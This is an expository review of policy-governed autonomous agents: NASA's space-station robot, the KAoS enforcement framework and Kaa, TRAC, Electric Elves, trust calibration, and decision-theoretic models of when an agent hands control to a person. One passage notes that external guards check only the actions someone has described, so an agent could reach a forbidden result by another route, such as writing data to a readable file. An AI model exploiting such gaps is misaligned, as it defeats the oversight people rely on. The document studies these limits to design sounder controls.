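# Trust and control in teams of people and policy-governed autonomous agents

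## Agents that work under explicit rules, and what it means to trust them

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Some agents follow policies, which are explicit rules about what the agent may, must or must not do. People can change these rules without rewriting the agent. The hope is that a person who knows the rules can partly predict what the agent will do, and so can work beside it without watching it all the time. Much of the early research came from projects at NASA and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, around 2000. The same questions about trust and control now arise with the language-model agents that write software and run commands on their users' computers.

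### A robot for the space station

NASA's Ames Research Center began developing the Personal Satellite Assistant, a flying robot intended mainly for the International Space Station, in 1998. In *Adjustable Autonomy and Teamwork for the Personal Satellite Assistant*, Bradshaw, Sierhuis and colleagues described a softball-sized machine that would move through the cabin on ducted fans and carry gas, temperature and fire sensors and video-call equipment. Their first argument for it was the value of astronauts' time, which they thought might cost hundreds of dollars a minute.

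*The Personal Satellite Assistant* (Dorais and Gawdiak, 2003) describes an imagined day with the robot on board. While an astronaut works at a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall, control of her robot passes to a scientist on the ground, who flies it around her to get a better view. Later the robot finds that a wrench she needs for her next job is missing and asks permission to search for it. She agrees, and a central server sends two more robots to help. Ground staff ask before they borrow the robot to inspect a trouble spot nearby. When the crew goes to sleep, the robot recharges and sets off on patrol, starting with places that recently had a fire or a pressure leak.

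Before Mary could sleep through that patrol, she would need to know that the robot would not hit anything. This was hard to engineer because a floating robot, unlike a wheeled one, cannot measure distance by counting wheel turns, or brake and work out where it is when it loses track of its position. Nobody had yet written safety standards for autonomous machines inside the station. Mary would also need to know who was steering the robot at any moment, and which decisions it would bring to her. Dorais and Gawdiak required that the operator understand what the robot was doing and why.

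No crew had tested any of this, so Mary's day is good evidence of what the designers wanted but not of how a crew would have taken to the robot. The prototype that began working in 2001 was a 12-inch sphere, which its designers found uncomfortably large for people to be around. They tested it on the ground and in simulation. In June 2004 a Military.com article, *red round tricorder prepped for space* (2004), reported that after six years of development it was still unclear whether the robot would ever reach orbit.

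### Rules, and two senses of autonomy

We can restate parts of the scenario as rules. "Do not start a search without Mary's consent" is an authorization policy, which permits or forbids an action in a given context. "Tell Mission Control when Mary finishes early" is an obligation policy, which requires an action in a given context or waives such a requirement. Designers can rely on the agent to read and obey these rules, or they can place a component outside the agent that checks its actions and blocks the forbidden ones, as in KAoS, the framework that Bradshaw and colleagues were adapting for the robot.

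People call a machine autonomous in two senses that are easy to confuse. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do something unaided, such as finding a way through a module. Self-directedness is the freedom to do it without anyone's permission. A robot may be able to carry out a search but have no right to begin one. It is more dangerous for a crew to let a robot patrol a module in which it cannot reliably tell where it is. Policies affect only self-directedness, so a rule can forbid that patrol but cannot improve the robot's navigation.

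Adjustable autonomy means changing, while the system runs, what an agent may do or decide without a person. Bradshaw and colleagues listed several things that could vary: how complex a command the robot may execute, which of its subsystems it may run by itself, how long it may act alone, and when it may override a person at the controls, such as someone about to fly it into a wall. They wanted to set these limits so that people could give the robot as little attention as possible while still feeling comfortable that nothing would go wrong.

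More autonomy does not always save attention. Dorais and Gawdiak gave the example of the video recorder, which people did not bother to program because setting it up was more complicated and error-prone than recording by hand.

Transfer of control is narrower than adjustable autonomy. It means passing the right to make a particular decision from agent to person or back, as when the scientist on the ground takes over deciding where Mary's robot flies. In an intervention, a person stops, corrects or overrides the agent. Mary intervenes if she orders the robot to stop searching, which doesn't require changing the rules it works under.

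### Trust and reliance

Most of this literature uses the definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is relevant only when the person depends on the agent for something.

Reliance is what the person does, such as handing over a task, accepting an answer or leaving the robot unwatched. Lee and See described a sequence in which beliefs about the agent shape the attitude of trust, that attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this last step. An operator may trust an automatic system and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Heavy workload and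 people's confidence in their own skill also change what they do.

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See opened with examples of both. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

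Lee and See sorted the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An explicit policy mostly supplies information about process. This is valuable when an agent has no track record, because Mary could learn the robot's rules before its first flight. But a rule that lets the robot diagnose leaks doesn't show how often its diagnoses are right. Lee and See also drew on research suggesting that trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. A crew that had read the rules but never seen the robot work would have roughly that kind of trust.

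### Calibrated trust, with numbers

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task in hand. Over-trust exceeds that reliability, and under-trust falls short of it. Suppose a robot is right 90% of the time when it looks for missing equipment and 60% of the time when it diagnoses a leak, while an astronaut working unaided gets 80% right at both. Over 100 jobs of each kind:

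| What the astronaut believes about the robot | What she does | Right answers out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% reliable on equipment, 60% on leaks | Hands over the equipment searches, keeps the leaks | 170 |
| 75% reliable at everything | Does it all herself | 160 |
| 85% reliable at everything | Hands it all over | 150 |

The astronaut who estimates 75% is right about the robot's average, but her estimate is 15 points too low for one task and 15 points too high for the other. The astronaut who estimates 85%, perhaps because her first few requests were all for missing tools, ends up worse off than she would be without the robot.

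Both of them lack what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting each function separately instead of trusting the system as a whole. Trust should also change with conditions. For example, a robot that navigates by camera deserves less trust in a module full of smoke.

A policy can include such distinctions. For example, it might let the robot search for equipment alone but require a person to confirm every leak diagnosis. The astronaut then no longer has to remember the two percentages, though somebody must still have measured them.

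Even the best division of work leaves errors. The astronaut who hands over 100 equipment searches will accept about 10 wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments that judge people's use of AI advice case by case. By that standard, each of the 10 is an instance of over-reliance, or accepting incorrect advice, while rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. This standard is far more demanding than calibrated trust, and it is close to what people must do when they answer an approval prompt, which is a request to allow one specific action before the agent takes it. A general sense that the agent is right 90% of the time does not help much in deciding whether this action is one of the other 10%. The evidence is still thin, especially for trained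 crews, because only 22 studies met the review's criteria and 20 of them used novices.

### How researchers measure trust

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) groups existing measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. Researchers rely mostly on the first two. A questionnaire may ask people how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust the agent". A behavioural measure counts how often people use an automated aid, or how often they change their own judgement when the aid contradicts it.

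Questionnaires and observed behaviour each have a weakness as measures of trust, and neither makes up for the other's. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that many questionnaires confuse trust as an attitude with trust as an intention to act. People also remember imperfectly how they felt about a system. Behaviour can have more than one explanation. One astronaut may let the robot search because she thinks it is good at searching, and another because she is too busy to search herself, but a log would record the same decision for both.

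Measures of trust and measures of dependence often diverge. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in automation with how much they depended on it, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes the relationship as generally positive but widely varying in strength, with workload, risk and the automation's performance also affecting whether people use it. The two accounts are compatible because a positive relationship can be too weak to predict what a particular person will do.

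*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* discusses studies that differ on how closely people's reported trust matches their behaviour. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between the two. Schmitt and colleagues, who had people answer comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot, found such a gap that they called it a "trust reliance paradox".

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) offers one explanation for why trust and reliance can differ, based on interviews and think-aloud sessions with students. The students had little trust in AI systems, which they said invented facts and were weak at mathematics, yet they relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts but relied on them little. The study found that judgements of competence shaped the students' trust, while their reliance depended more on social factors, including barriers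 that kept them from turning to experts they trusted. Interviews of this kind can reveal a mechanism, but they cannot establish how common it is.

A claim that a set of policies "increases trust" may mean that people give the agent higher ratings or that they delegate more to it, and one can happen without the other. Neither result shows that the trust is deserved. To show that, a researcher also has to know how often the agent was right.

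### Teammates and supervisors

Supervision is one-way, with a person watching a machine, giving it commands and correcting it. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues were interested in machines that work less like tools and more like teammates, which takes more than supervision. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of drivers who coordinate by obeying the rules of the road but are not a team, because they share no goal. Members of a team commit resources to a joint task, pass up opportunities that conflict with it, and tell the others when they can no longer do their part. To do this, they must observe one another's state and intentions, predict one another's actions well enough to plan around them, and direct one another when plans change. While Mary's hands are in the glovebox, she needs some sign that the scientist on the ground is now flying the robot,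 confidence that it will keep clear of her face, and a way to send it off by voice. The robot also needs information about her, such as her schedule and current task. Policies help most with prediction, since a rule about minimum distance lets Mary plan without looking up. They can also require an agent to report its own failures. Formal theories of shared intention would imply that duty, but in their most general form they require more computation than any machine can supply, and Bradshaw and colleagues planned to weaken them for the robot.

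### Kinds of evidence

Research on these agents ranges from proofs to usage logs, and one type of evidence often cannot answer questions that require another. Design theory can show what a set of rules guarantees, for example that a forbidden action stays blocked whatever the agent attempts, provided the blocking component works. It does not show whether people will trust the agent. Researchers can use decision theory to calculate when asking a person is worth the delay, but they need estimates of the harm from waiting and the chance of error.

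Trials with crews come closer to real work. Most space trials are analogue missions, which are rehearsals on Earth in a desert or a sealed habitat. They can reveal that a system breaks down in the field or that a crew stops using it, but they involve only a handful of people and have no comparison group, so they can rarely show that the policies caused the outcome. In office deployments, people with their own deadlines use the system in ordinary work for months, although users who helped build it may be unusually patient with it.

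Laboratory experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, because the researcher can change one thing, such as whether the agent explains itself, and hold the rest fixed. But participants usually know the agent for only an hour or so and have little to lose, which reduces the vulnerability that Lee and See include in their definition of trust. Surveys of current products can show which rules and controls companies offer, and a compliance test can check whether an agent follows them. Records of use cover far more people than any experiment and show how often they approve an agent's actions or interrupt it. These behavioural measures are ambiguous, however, because a click on "allow" looks the same in the log whether or not the person read the request.

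## Design theory: rules enforced outside the agent

KAoS is a set of software services for writing policies and imposing them on agents. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, many of them at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, developed it with support from NASA, DARPA and the US Navy. They argued at length for blocking forbidden actions from outside the agent (external enforcement) rather than relying on the agent to obey (self-compliance).

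### From trust to policy

*Toward trustworthy adjustable autonomy in KAoS* (Bradshaw et al.) holds that trust in an agent depends on judgements of how competent it is, how benevolent it is, and how quickly and reliably someone could bring it into compliance if things went wrong. Competence and benevolence resemble the grounds for trust that Lee and See called performance and purpose. Compliance differs because it concerns the person's power over the agent. Someone might accept a clumsy robot that she can stop at once but refuse a more skilful one that she can't.

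The next premise is that policy can help with each of these. Rules can confine an agent to the work it does well. External enforcement can restrain a faulty or malicious agent. People can change a policy while the system runs, so they can correct the agent's behaviour as soon as they see a problem. If all this is true, people can keep giving the agent more freedom as long as their trust stays at an acceptable level, and take that freedom back when trust drops.

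Enforcement reduces the harm from a mistake about an agent's benevolence, but it does not make the agent benevolent or give anyone evidence that it is. A person who lets a stranger's agent run under KAoS is mostly trusting KAoS, so the argument also depends on the enforcing software being sound and hard to subvert. *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS* (Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, 2003) sets a design goal that the framework keep enforcing policy when any combination of its components fails or comes under attack, but it reports no test of whether the framework does so.

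### Why the rules sit outside

In most other systems that govern agents with norms, designers fix the norms in advance or each agent adopts them through its own deliberation, and incentives and penalties get agents to comply. Bradshaw and colleagues instead wanted people to be able to change a policy at any time. They wanted policies to bind agents that had not consented to them and might not even know about them, and to prevent harmful actions where possible instead of punishing agents later.

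Their reasons were largely practical. An organisation may have to work with agents written by many different programmers, none of whom had KAoS in mind. Some agents will be too simple to reason about rules, and some will have bugs. If compliance depended on each agent's reasoning, the system would be only as safe as its worst agent. An outside component can apply the same rule to all of them, including agents that join later.

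*A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2006) adds that robot developers usually build limits such as a maximum speed into the program, where the operator can neither read nor change them. The paper cites an accident in which an unmanned aircraft obeyed an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots. The operators knew the speed limit for taxiing, but the aircraft had no information about it. An external rule limiting speed on the ground could have blocked the command. Because the mistake was a person's, the case shows that external rules can protect people from their own errors as well as from bad agents.

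### What an agent can do, may do and must do

The designers of KAoS decide how much freedom an agent should have by sorting actions into overlapping sets. Some sets contain what the agent is able to do (autonomy as self-sufficiency), and others contain what the rules allow or require it to do (autonomy as self-directedness).

| Set | Which actions it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential | Every action by any actor that someone has represented in the system's formal vocabulary | Flying, searching, repairing a leak |
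| Possible | Potential actions that some actor could plausibly carry out in the present situation | Searching a module, as long as its hatch is open |
| Performable | Possible actions for which a given actor has the ability and resources, alone or with others | The robot can search the module but cannot repair the leak |
| Permitted | Actions that the authorization policies allow | Searching, once the astronaut has agreed |
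| Available | Actions that are both possible and permitted | Searching the open module with her consent |
| Achievable | Available actions that the actor is likely to complete | Finding a wrench, if the robot's camera works well enough |
| Obligated | Actions that the obligation policies require | Reporting a pressure leak |

In set notation, performable ⊆ possible ⊆ potential, available = possible ∩ permitted, and achievable ⊆ available. The rules alone determine which actions are permitted or obligated, so an agent can be permitted or obligated to do something it is unable to do.

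This gives the phrase "bounds matched to competence" a fairly exact meaning, which is that an agent should be permitted only the actions it is likely to achieve. A robot has too much freedom if it may patrol a module in which it loses its position, and too little if it could search reliably but must take up the crew's attention by asking each time. Johnson and colleagues warned that a crude robot with unlimited freedom is dangerous and that an able robot under too many constraints will never be fully useful.

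The sets also show how rules can go wrong. An action may be both obligated and forbidden, which means that policies conflict. Or the agent may no longer be able to perform an obligated action, for instance because a part has broken.

### Four types of policy and two defaults

KAoS has two kinds of authorization policy and two kinds of obligation policy:

- A positive authorization (A+) permits an action, such as entering a closed area during an emergency.
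- A negative authorization (A-) forbids one, such as entering that area at any other time.
- A positive obligation (O+) requires an action, such as warning people before moving.
- A negative obligation (O-) waives a requirement, such as the duty to beep while the crew is asleep.

Each policy names the actors it covers, the action and the circumstances. A general policy such as "Robots must warn before moving" applies to every robot, including new ones, and each can comply in its own way, by beeping or flashing its lights.

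A default determines whether an agent may take an action when no policy applies to it. A permissive default allows the action, and a restrictive default forbids it. Bradshaw and colleagues called these "democracy" and "tyranny", and let administrators choose one for each group of agents. The permissive default keeps agents useful when the rule-writers have forgotten something, but the restrictive default is safer.

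Policies written by different people will clash. KAoS detects when an action is both permitted and forbidden, both required and waived, or both required and forbidden. Users give each policy a numeric priority, and KAoS keeps the higher-priority policy and narrows the other only as much as needed to remove the clash.

One worked case comes from a DARPA exercise about a military coalition. The invented country of Arabello forbids everyone at its headquarters to send messages to outsiders. Then its administrators want one agent, Arabello Intel, to send the coalition reports about enemy submarines, and they give this permission the higher priority. A message has a sender, a destination and some content, so each policy covers a block in a space with those dimensions. KAoS cuts the permitted block out of the forbidden one and describes what is left as three smaller prohibitions:

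| Sender | Destination | Forbidden content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone at headquarters except Arabello Intel | Anyone outside Arabello | Everything |
| Arabello Intel | Outsiders who do not belong to the coalition | Everything |
| Arabello Intel | Members of the coalition | Whatever fails the submarine filter |

Together with the new permission, these cover exactly the same messages as the original ban. An administrator sees and approves the result before it takes effect. In limited tests on an ordinary computer of the time, KAoS resolved such conflicts in a fraction of a second, although entering each new policy into its theorem prover took about ten times as long. These times support the premise that people can change the rules almost at once, provided they notice the need.

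### One request through the guard

Johnson and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on real robots in a NASA project with a Mars exploration scenario. An astronaut on a simulated spacewalk wants one of two nearby robots to take his picture.

1. Beforehand, an operator writes the policies in a graphical editor. A central directory service checks them for conflicts and sends them to a guard on each robot, which keeps its own copy.
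2. The astronaut asks the first robot for a picture. It is too far away, so it must move closer first.
3. The command to move passes through the communication layer, where KAoS can intercept it. If no current policy concerned movement, the command would go straight to the motors. Here one does, so the software translates the command into the vocabulary of the policies.
4. The guard finds a negative authorization that forbids this robot to move, because of an earlier task, and the command goes no further. A check of this kind takes about ten milliseconds.
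5. Without the move, the picture fails, and the failure triggers two obligations. The robot must tell the astronaut, and it must try to pass the job to another machine with a camera if he agrees.
6. The second robot accepts the job. It may move, but an obligation requires it to give a warning first. It beeps, drives over and takes the picture.

The robots needed only to move, beep and take pictures, and the operator's policies supplied everything that looked like teamwork. The rule at step 4 also applied to a request that did not mention movement, because KAoS checked the steps of the task as well as the task itself.

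The strength of enforcement depends on where the controls are placed. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, controls in the operating system or virtual machine are strongest because they apply to any program, however it was written. Other controls extend a particular agent platform, and an agent's code needs a small change to come under them. Agents without this change receive very few permissions.

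Obligations are harder to enforce because a guard cannot block an omission. External enforcement therefore gives much firmer assurance that an agent will not do something than that it will. If an agent must report to its supervisor every five minutes, the enforcer usually just monitors whether it does. If the agent fails to report, the enforcer can look for the fault or reduce the agent's permissions. KAoS also has "enablers", which carry out the duty for the agent, in this case by querying its status and sending the report. An enabler ensures that a report arrives, but the report will be wrong if the agent gives the wrong status.

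### Kaa, which adjusts the rules

A person cannot always be there to change a policy when circumstances change, so KAoS has a component called Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy) that can change it instead. *Kaa* (2005) introduced the component and described a demonstration in Navy-sponsored research on clearing mines.

Kaa uses influence diagrams, which link the available choices to the relevant uncertain facts and to the value of each outcome. From such a diagram, a program can calculate the expected utility of each choice, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Kaa compares the expected utility of making no change with that of various changes, such as granting a permission or waiving a duty, and makes a change only if that change has a higher expected utility. Policies also bind Kaa, so people can decide in advance which adjustments it may make.

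An easy case comes from a security-robot project. An operator had closed an area to robots, and a fire broke out inside it. Kaa made a one-time exception to let in robots that could help. Most operators would probably have done the same, and they could have written the exception themselves. Two other examples from Kaa's designers are harder.

In one example, a robot has a duty to beep before it moves, but its beeper fails. If the duty stays in force, the robot cannot move without breaking it, so Kaa suspends the duty and the robot moves silently.

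Whether that is right depends on numbers that Kaa must obtain. Suppose the delay from staying put reduces utility by 10 units and injuring someone reduces it by 5,000. Moving silently then has the higher expected utility as long as it adds less than 0.2% to the chance of an injury. The added risk is surely below that on an empty test field, but it may not be beside an astronaut with her back turned. The people at most risk are those who have learned the rule, because they take silence to mean that the robot will stay where it is. The adjustment deserves trust if Kaa has good evidence that nobody is near, or if it tells the people who are. The wording of the rule also matters. If it required the robot to "warn" people, a robot with a broken beeper could flash its lights instead, and the rule would not need to be suspended.

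In the other example, a robot finds an object and cannot tell whether it is a mine. Policy requires it to ask the operator, but the operator does not answer. Kaa may then give the robot authority to decide for itself.

This case is less comfortable than the fire, because the robot gains authority just when it is known to be unsure. The operator's silence adds no information about the object and only makes waiting worse. The robot's best choice depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Suppose it is 70% confident that the object is harmless, and that driving people over a mine is 100 times as bad as a needless detour. Declaring the object harmless then has an expected harm equal to 30 needless detours, while treating it as a mine has an expected harm of 0.7. In these conditions, it would be reasonable to trust the robot with authority to mark doubtful objects as mines,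 but not to declare them harmless. KAoS policies are detailed enough to allow one and forbid the other, but a person has to think of the distinction before the operator goes silent.

### TRAC and Electric Elves

Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2006) divided control differently in *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, distinguishing user-based from agent-based autonomy.

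TRAC, from the research institute SRI International, is user-based. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes it as a way for one supervisor to direct many agents, and presents a prototype called TIGER, built around a simulated hurricane in Central America. TIGER's agents control trucks and helicopters that survey damage and respond to emergencies. An agent acts alone unless the supervisor has said otherwise. A permission requirement makes it seek approval before a class of actions, such as abandoning a survey task with a priority above 3. A consultation requirement passes a class of decisions to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base. The supervisor can also state preferences about method, such as keeping two helicopters in reserve for evacuations.

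Inside each agent, a program matches new goals and events to a library of plans and ranks the plans that apply. Before the program carries out the top-ranked plan, control plans check it against the permission requirements and consult the supervisor if necessary. If she refuses, the program moves down the ranking until it finds an acceptable plan or runs out.

Myers and Morley say that TRAC's requirements can block an agent's actions. The agent does not deliberate about whether to obey, so "self-compliance" is too simple a description. But the blocking happens inside the agent's own machinery, so TRAC can constrain only agents built this way, not those written by outsiders.

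A problem much like the broken beeper also arose in TRAC. In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, Myers and Morley (2002) imagined a supervisor who tells the agents to take on any medical emergency that involves more than five people. If one occurs while every vehicle is busy, the agents can only ignore it, and the supervisor's rule forbids that. She plainly wanted them to free a vehicle. Myers and Morley's solution lets the agent consider more options, including changes to what it is already doing, and drop a piece of guidance when it has to. Kaa handled the beeper by waiving the rule. TRAC can also try to change the situation so that the agent can follow the rule, which is closer to what the person who wrote it wanted.

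Electric Elves was a set of assistant agents that handled meetings and similar chores for an office. Each agent chose whether to make a decision itself or pass it to a person by weighing the harm from an error against the harm from waiting. Bradshaw and colleagues noted that the underlying method combines this reasoning with hard safety constraints, but assumes that the agents are all of the same kind and motivated to cooperate.

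| System | Who starts an adjustment | Who has the last word | Who enforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAC | The supervisor, by changing the guidance | The supervisor | Control plans inside the agent |
| Electric Elves | The agent | The agent, unless it has passed the decision to a person who answers in time | The agent itself |
| KAoS with Kaa | A person, an agent or Kaa | The people who write the policies, including those that bind Kaa | Guards and enforcers outside the agent |

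KAoS is the only one of the three designed for agents that might not cooperate. Its entry under "last word" means that people have the final say on the rules, but not on every decision made under them. When the operator in the minefield fails to answer, a program compares expected utilities to choose who decides, much as in Electric Elves. Kaa does this calculation instead of the agent, which helps if the agent is untrustworthy but not if the estimates are poor.

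### How well the premises hold

None of this work measured users' trust. It consists of design argument, worked examples and demonstrations staged by its designers, and the only numbers it reports are about computing speed. In 2006, Johnson and colleagues still listed measuring the benefits of policy quantitatively as their next step. The demonstrations show that people can build such a system and that it can stop a real robot. The claim that users would trust the robot more, or would be right to, depends on the premises of the design argument.

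One weakness is that a guard can check only what someone has described. KAoS requires descriptions only of robot actions that might fall under a policy, and it lets through unchecked any action that no current policy covers. A rule against sending unencrypted messages to outsiders, for example, would not stop an agent from writing the same information to a file that outsiders can read, unless somebody had classed that as communication. The problem is at least as serious for language-model agents, which can often reach the same result with many different commands.

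The designers of KAoS have a partial answer. A restrictive default blocks any action the rules do not mention, and operating-system controls can catch a program whatever its author called the action. But the restrictive default also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to allow, and operating-system controls work on files and network connections, which makes it hard to express a rule about "reports about enemy submarines". Johnson and colleagues also accepted that policies do not suit fast control loops such as balancing, so part of what a robot does will always lie outside them.

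A guard cannot make an agent more competent, but the designers reply that the bounds on an agent can follow its record. In the Navy project, policy limited the robots' authority to classify objects, based on the operator's assessment of their ability in that setting. The operator could loosen the limit as confidence in the robots grew. A robot that did worse than the others could have its own stricter policy.

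This is sensible but somewhat circular, because the policies are supposed to justify the same operator trust that determines them. An operator who overrates a robot at one task will write too loose a rule for it, and the guard will enforce that rule as written. Something other than the policy has to correct the operator's estimate. Johnson and colleagues said that good policies depend on experience in writing and testing them, which concedes much of the point.

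Automatic adjustment also reduces some of the predictability that explicit rules are meant to provide. Once Kaa can suspend a rule, a person also has to predict what Kaa will do, which requires knowing its probabilities and values. Some adjustments avoid this problem. In the security-robot project, Kaa also switched between prepared sets of permissions as the US government's public threat level changed, so anyone who knew the level could have worked out which set applied. A comparison of expected utilities is much harder for an outsider to follow.

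The designers' main reply is that Kaa makes only limited adjustments, within policies that people have set. These policies can also require notice or approval. In the Navy project, the robots could leave their task to restore a lost communication link. The designers thought this might alarm the supervisor, so they wrote a policy requiring the robots to get approval first. That works when the supervisor is available, but Kaa is most useful when nobody is, as in the minefield. The people affected can then rely only on the limits people set beforehand.

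## Decision theory: when an agent should hand a decision to a person

An agent that passes a decision to a person may get a better decision, but the person may reply late or never. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) models this trade-off mathematically for Electric Elves, a system in which each user had an assistant agent. One of the agent's jobs was to tell colleagues whether its user would be on time for a meeting. The user usually knew this better than the agent, but colleagues might already be waiting in the meeting room by the time the user answered.

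Earlier methods treated the transfer of control as a single choice between asking and acting. Scerri and colleagues let the agent plan several steps ahead, and called such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, the agent might ask the user, wait, postpone a meeting to give the user more time to respond, and finally decide for itself.

### The model

Four quantities determine how good a strategy is:

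- **Decision quality** is the expected value of a decision made at time t, written here as qH(t) for the human and qA(t) for the agent. An agent that rarely errs can still have low quality if its errors are very costly.
- **The chance of a reply** is a probability density p(t) over the moment at which the person answers.
- **The waiting cost** W(t) is what the team loses by having no decision until time t. It never falls, and it stops rising after a deadline, when the harm is complete.
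- **A time-buying action**, D, such as postponing the meeting, has a price and moves the team back to an earlier, cheaper point on the waiting-cost curve.

Letters in order describe a strategy. A means that the agent decides at once, and H means that it asks the human and waits indefinitely. H(5)A means that it asks, waits up to five minutes, then takes control back and decides. HA without a number means that it takes control back at the best possible time. The expected utilities (EU) of the three basic strategies are:

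EU(A) = qA(0) − W(0)

EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ p(t) × (qH(t) − W(t)) dt

EU(HA) = ∫₀^T p(t) × (qH(t) − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (qA(T) − W(T))

T is the time at which the agent takes control back, and S(T) is the probability that the person has not replied by then. For each possible moment of reply, the integrals subtract the utility lost by waiting until then from the quality of the person's decision, and weight the result by the chance of a reply at that moment. The last term of EU(HA) covers cases where no reply comes by T.

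### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a human decision is worth 10 and an agent decision 6. Reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so while no reply has arrived, one is as likely in the next minute as it was in the last. Waiting t minutes subtracts 0.02t² from the value of the decision, and there is no deadline.

Acting at once is worth 6.0. An agent that waits indefinitely always gets the decision worth 10, but the delay reduces that value. The average squared reply time is 2 × 10² = 200, so the average loss from waiting is 0.02 × 200 = 4, and this strategy is also worth 6.0.

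Suppose T minutes have passed without a reply. Replies arrive at a rate of 1/10 per minute, and each is worth 4 more than the agent's own decision, so further waiting gains 0.4 per minute. Delay also reduces the value by 0.04T per minute, the slope of 0.02T². The gain exceeds this loss until T = 10, so the agent should take control back after 10 minutes. The integral simplifies to EU(HA) = 6 + 0.4T × e^(−T/10), and its derivative, 0.4 × (1 − T/10) × e^(−T/10), is also zero at T = 10. The strategy is then worth 6 + 4/e, or about 7.47.

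| Strategy | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| A: act at once | 6.00 |
| H(5)A | 7.21 |
| H(10)A | 7.47 |
| H(20)A | 7.08 |
| H: wait indefinitely | 6.00 |

Most of the benefit comes from having some time limit, and the exact limit matters less. The agent should wait longer for people who reply quickly. With these numbers, the best limit is 100 divided by the mean reply time, both in minutes. Scerri and colleagues estimated that their users took about five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. Those averages would give limits of 20 minutes for the workstation and less than two minutes for the handheld device, where asking would gain less than 0.1 over acting alone.

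A time limit makes sense here only because the penalty for waiting accelerates. If the penalty were a steady 0.3 per minute, the gain of 0.4 would exceed it at every moment, and the agent should wait forever. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that an agent should eventually take back control if, at some point, the expected penalty for further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own.

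### The simpler rules

Scerri and colleagues compared their strategies with three kinds of rule from the 1990s. Under one, which Gunderson and Martin proposed for maintenance robots, the robot handed over control whenever its uncertainty was high. Under another, from Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues' 1998 paper on crewed Mars missions, *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, the machine transferred control when its wrong decision could do significant harm. Both rules depend only on the quality of the agent's decision, not on whether the person is available to respond.

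The third rule is to ask when the expected utility of asking is higher. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) calculates the expected cost of interrupting someone by averaging over guesses about what that person is attending to. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a scheduling assistant that acts, does nothing or opens a dialogue, depending on how likely the user is to want its help. The rule accounts for interruption, but LookOut has no provision for a person who doesn't answer. In the worked example, a one-off comparison would favour asking by 10 to 6 if it left out waiting, and would give a tie at 6.0 if it included waiting. Either way, the agent would miss the extra 1.47 that comes from being able to take control back.

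A fixed timeout is simple, but one that suits one decision can be bad for the next. Electric Elves used a five-minute timeout before the model replaced it. This works well when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the person's. If the agent's decision in the example is worth only 1, however, H(5)A is worth 4.2, less than the 6.0 from waiting indefinitely. The best limit is then 22.5 minutes, which gives 6.4.

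Scerri and colleagues also tested whether longer strategies were useful outside the office by generating random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers with different reply rates and decision quality. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When it grew fast, the best strategy was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance to reply and then act. Longer sequences were useful between these extremes. The 70% figure depends on how the researchers drew the random teams, and the harm from waiting grew exponentially in all of them, which favours taking control back.

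The model also roughly matched results from a different laboratory, where Goodrich and colleagues had measured how well four ways of controlling a robot performed as its operator neglected it more. When Scerri and colleagues described each of the four as a strategy, their equations produced curves of the same general shape. They did this after the fact and chose the settings themselves, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

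### Buying time

Suppose the agent pays a price c at time Δ for an action that moves the team back by d minutes on the waiting-cost curve. A decision at a later time t then has the utility:

q(t) − W(Δ) + W(Δ − d) − W(t − d) − c

The team still bears the cost up to Δ. From then on, costs build up as they would have done d minutes earlier.

In the worked example, suppose the agent can postpone the meeting by 10 minutes after waiting 10 minutes without a reply. The wait has already reduced the value by 2, whatever the agent does next. Leaving that loss aside, deciding now is worth 6, while postponing restarts the curve from zero and makes the next stretch worth 7.47 minus the penalty for postponing. Postponing is therefore worthwhile if the penalty is below 1.47. With a penalty of 0.5, the option to postpone raises the value of the whole strategy from 7.47 to about 7.83. The increase is modest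 because the agent needs the extra time in only 37% of cases.

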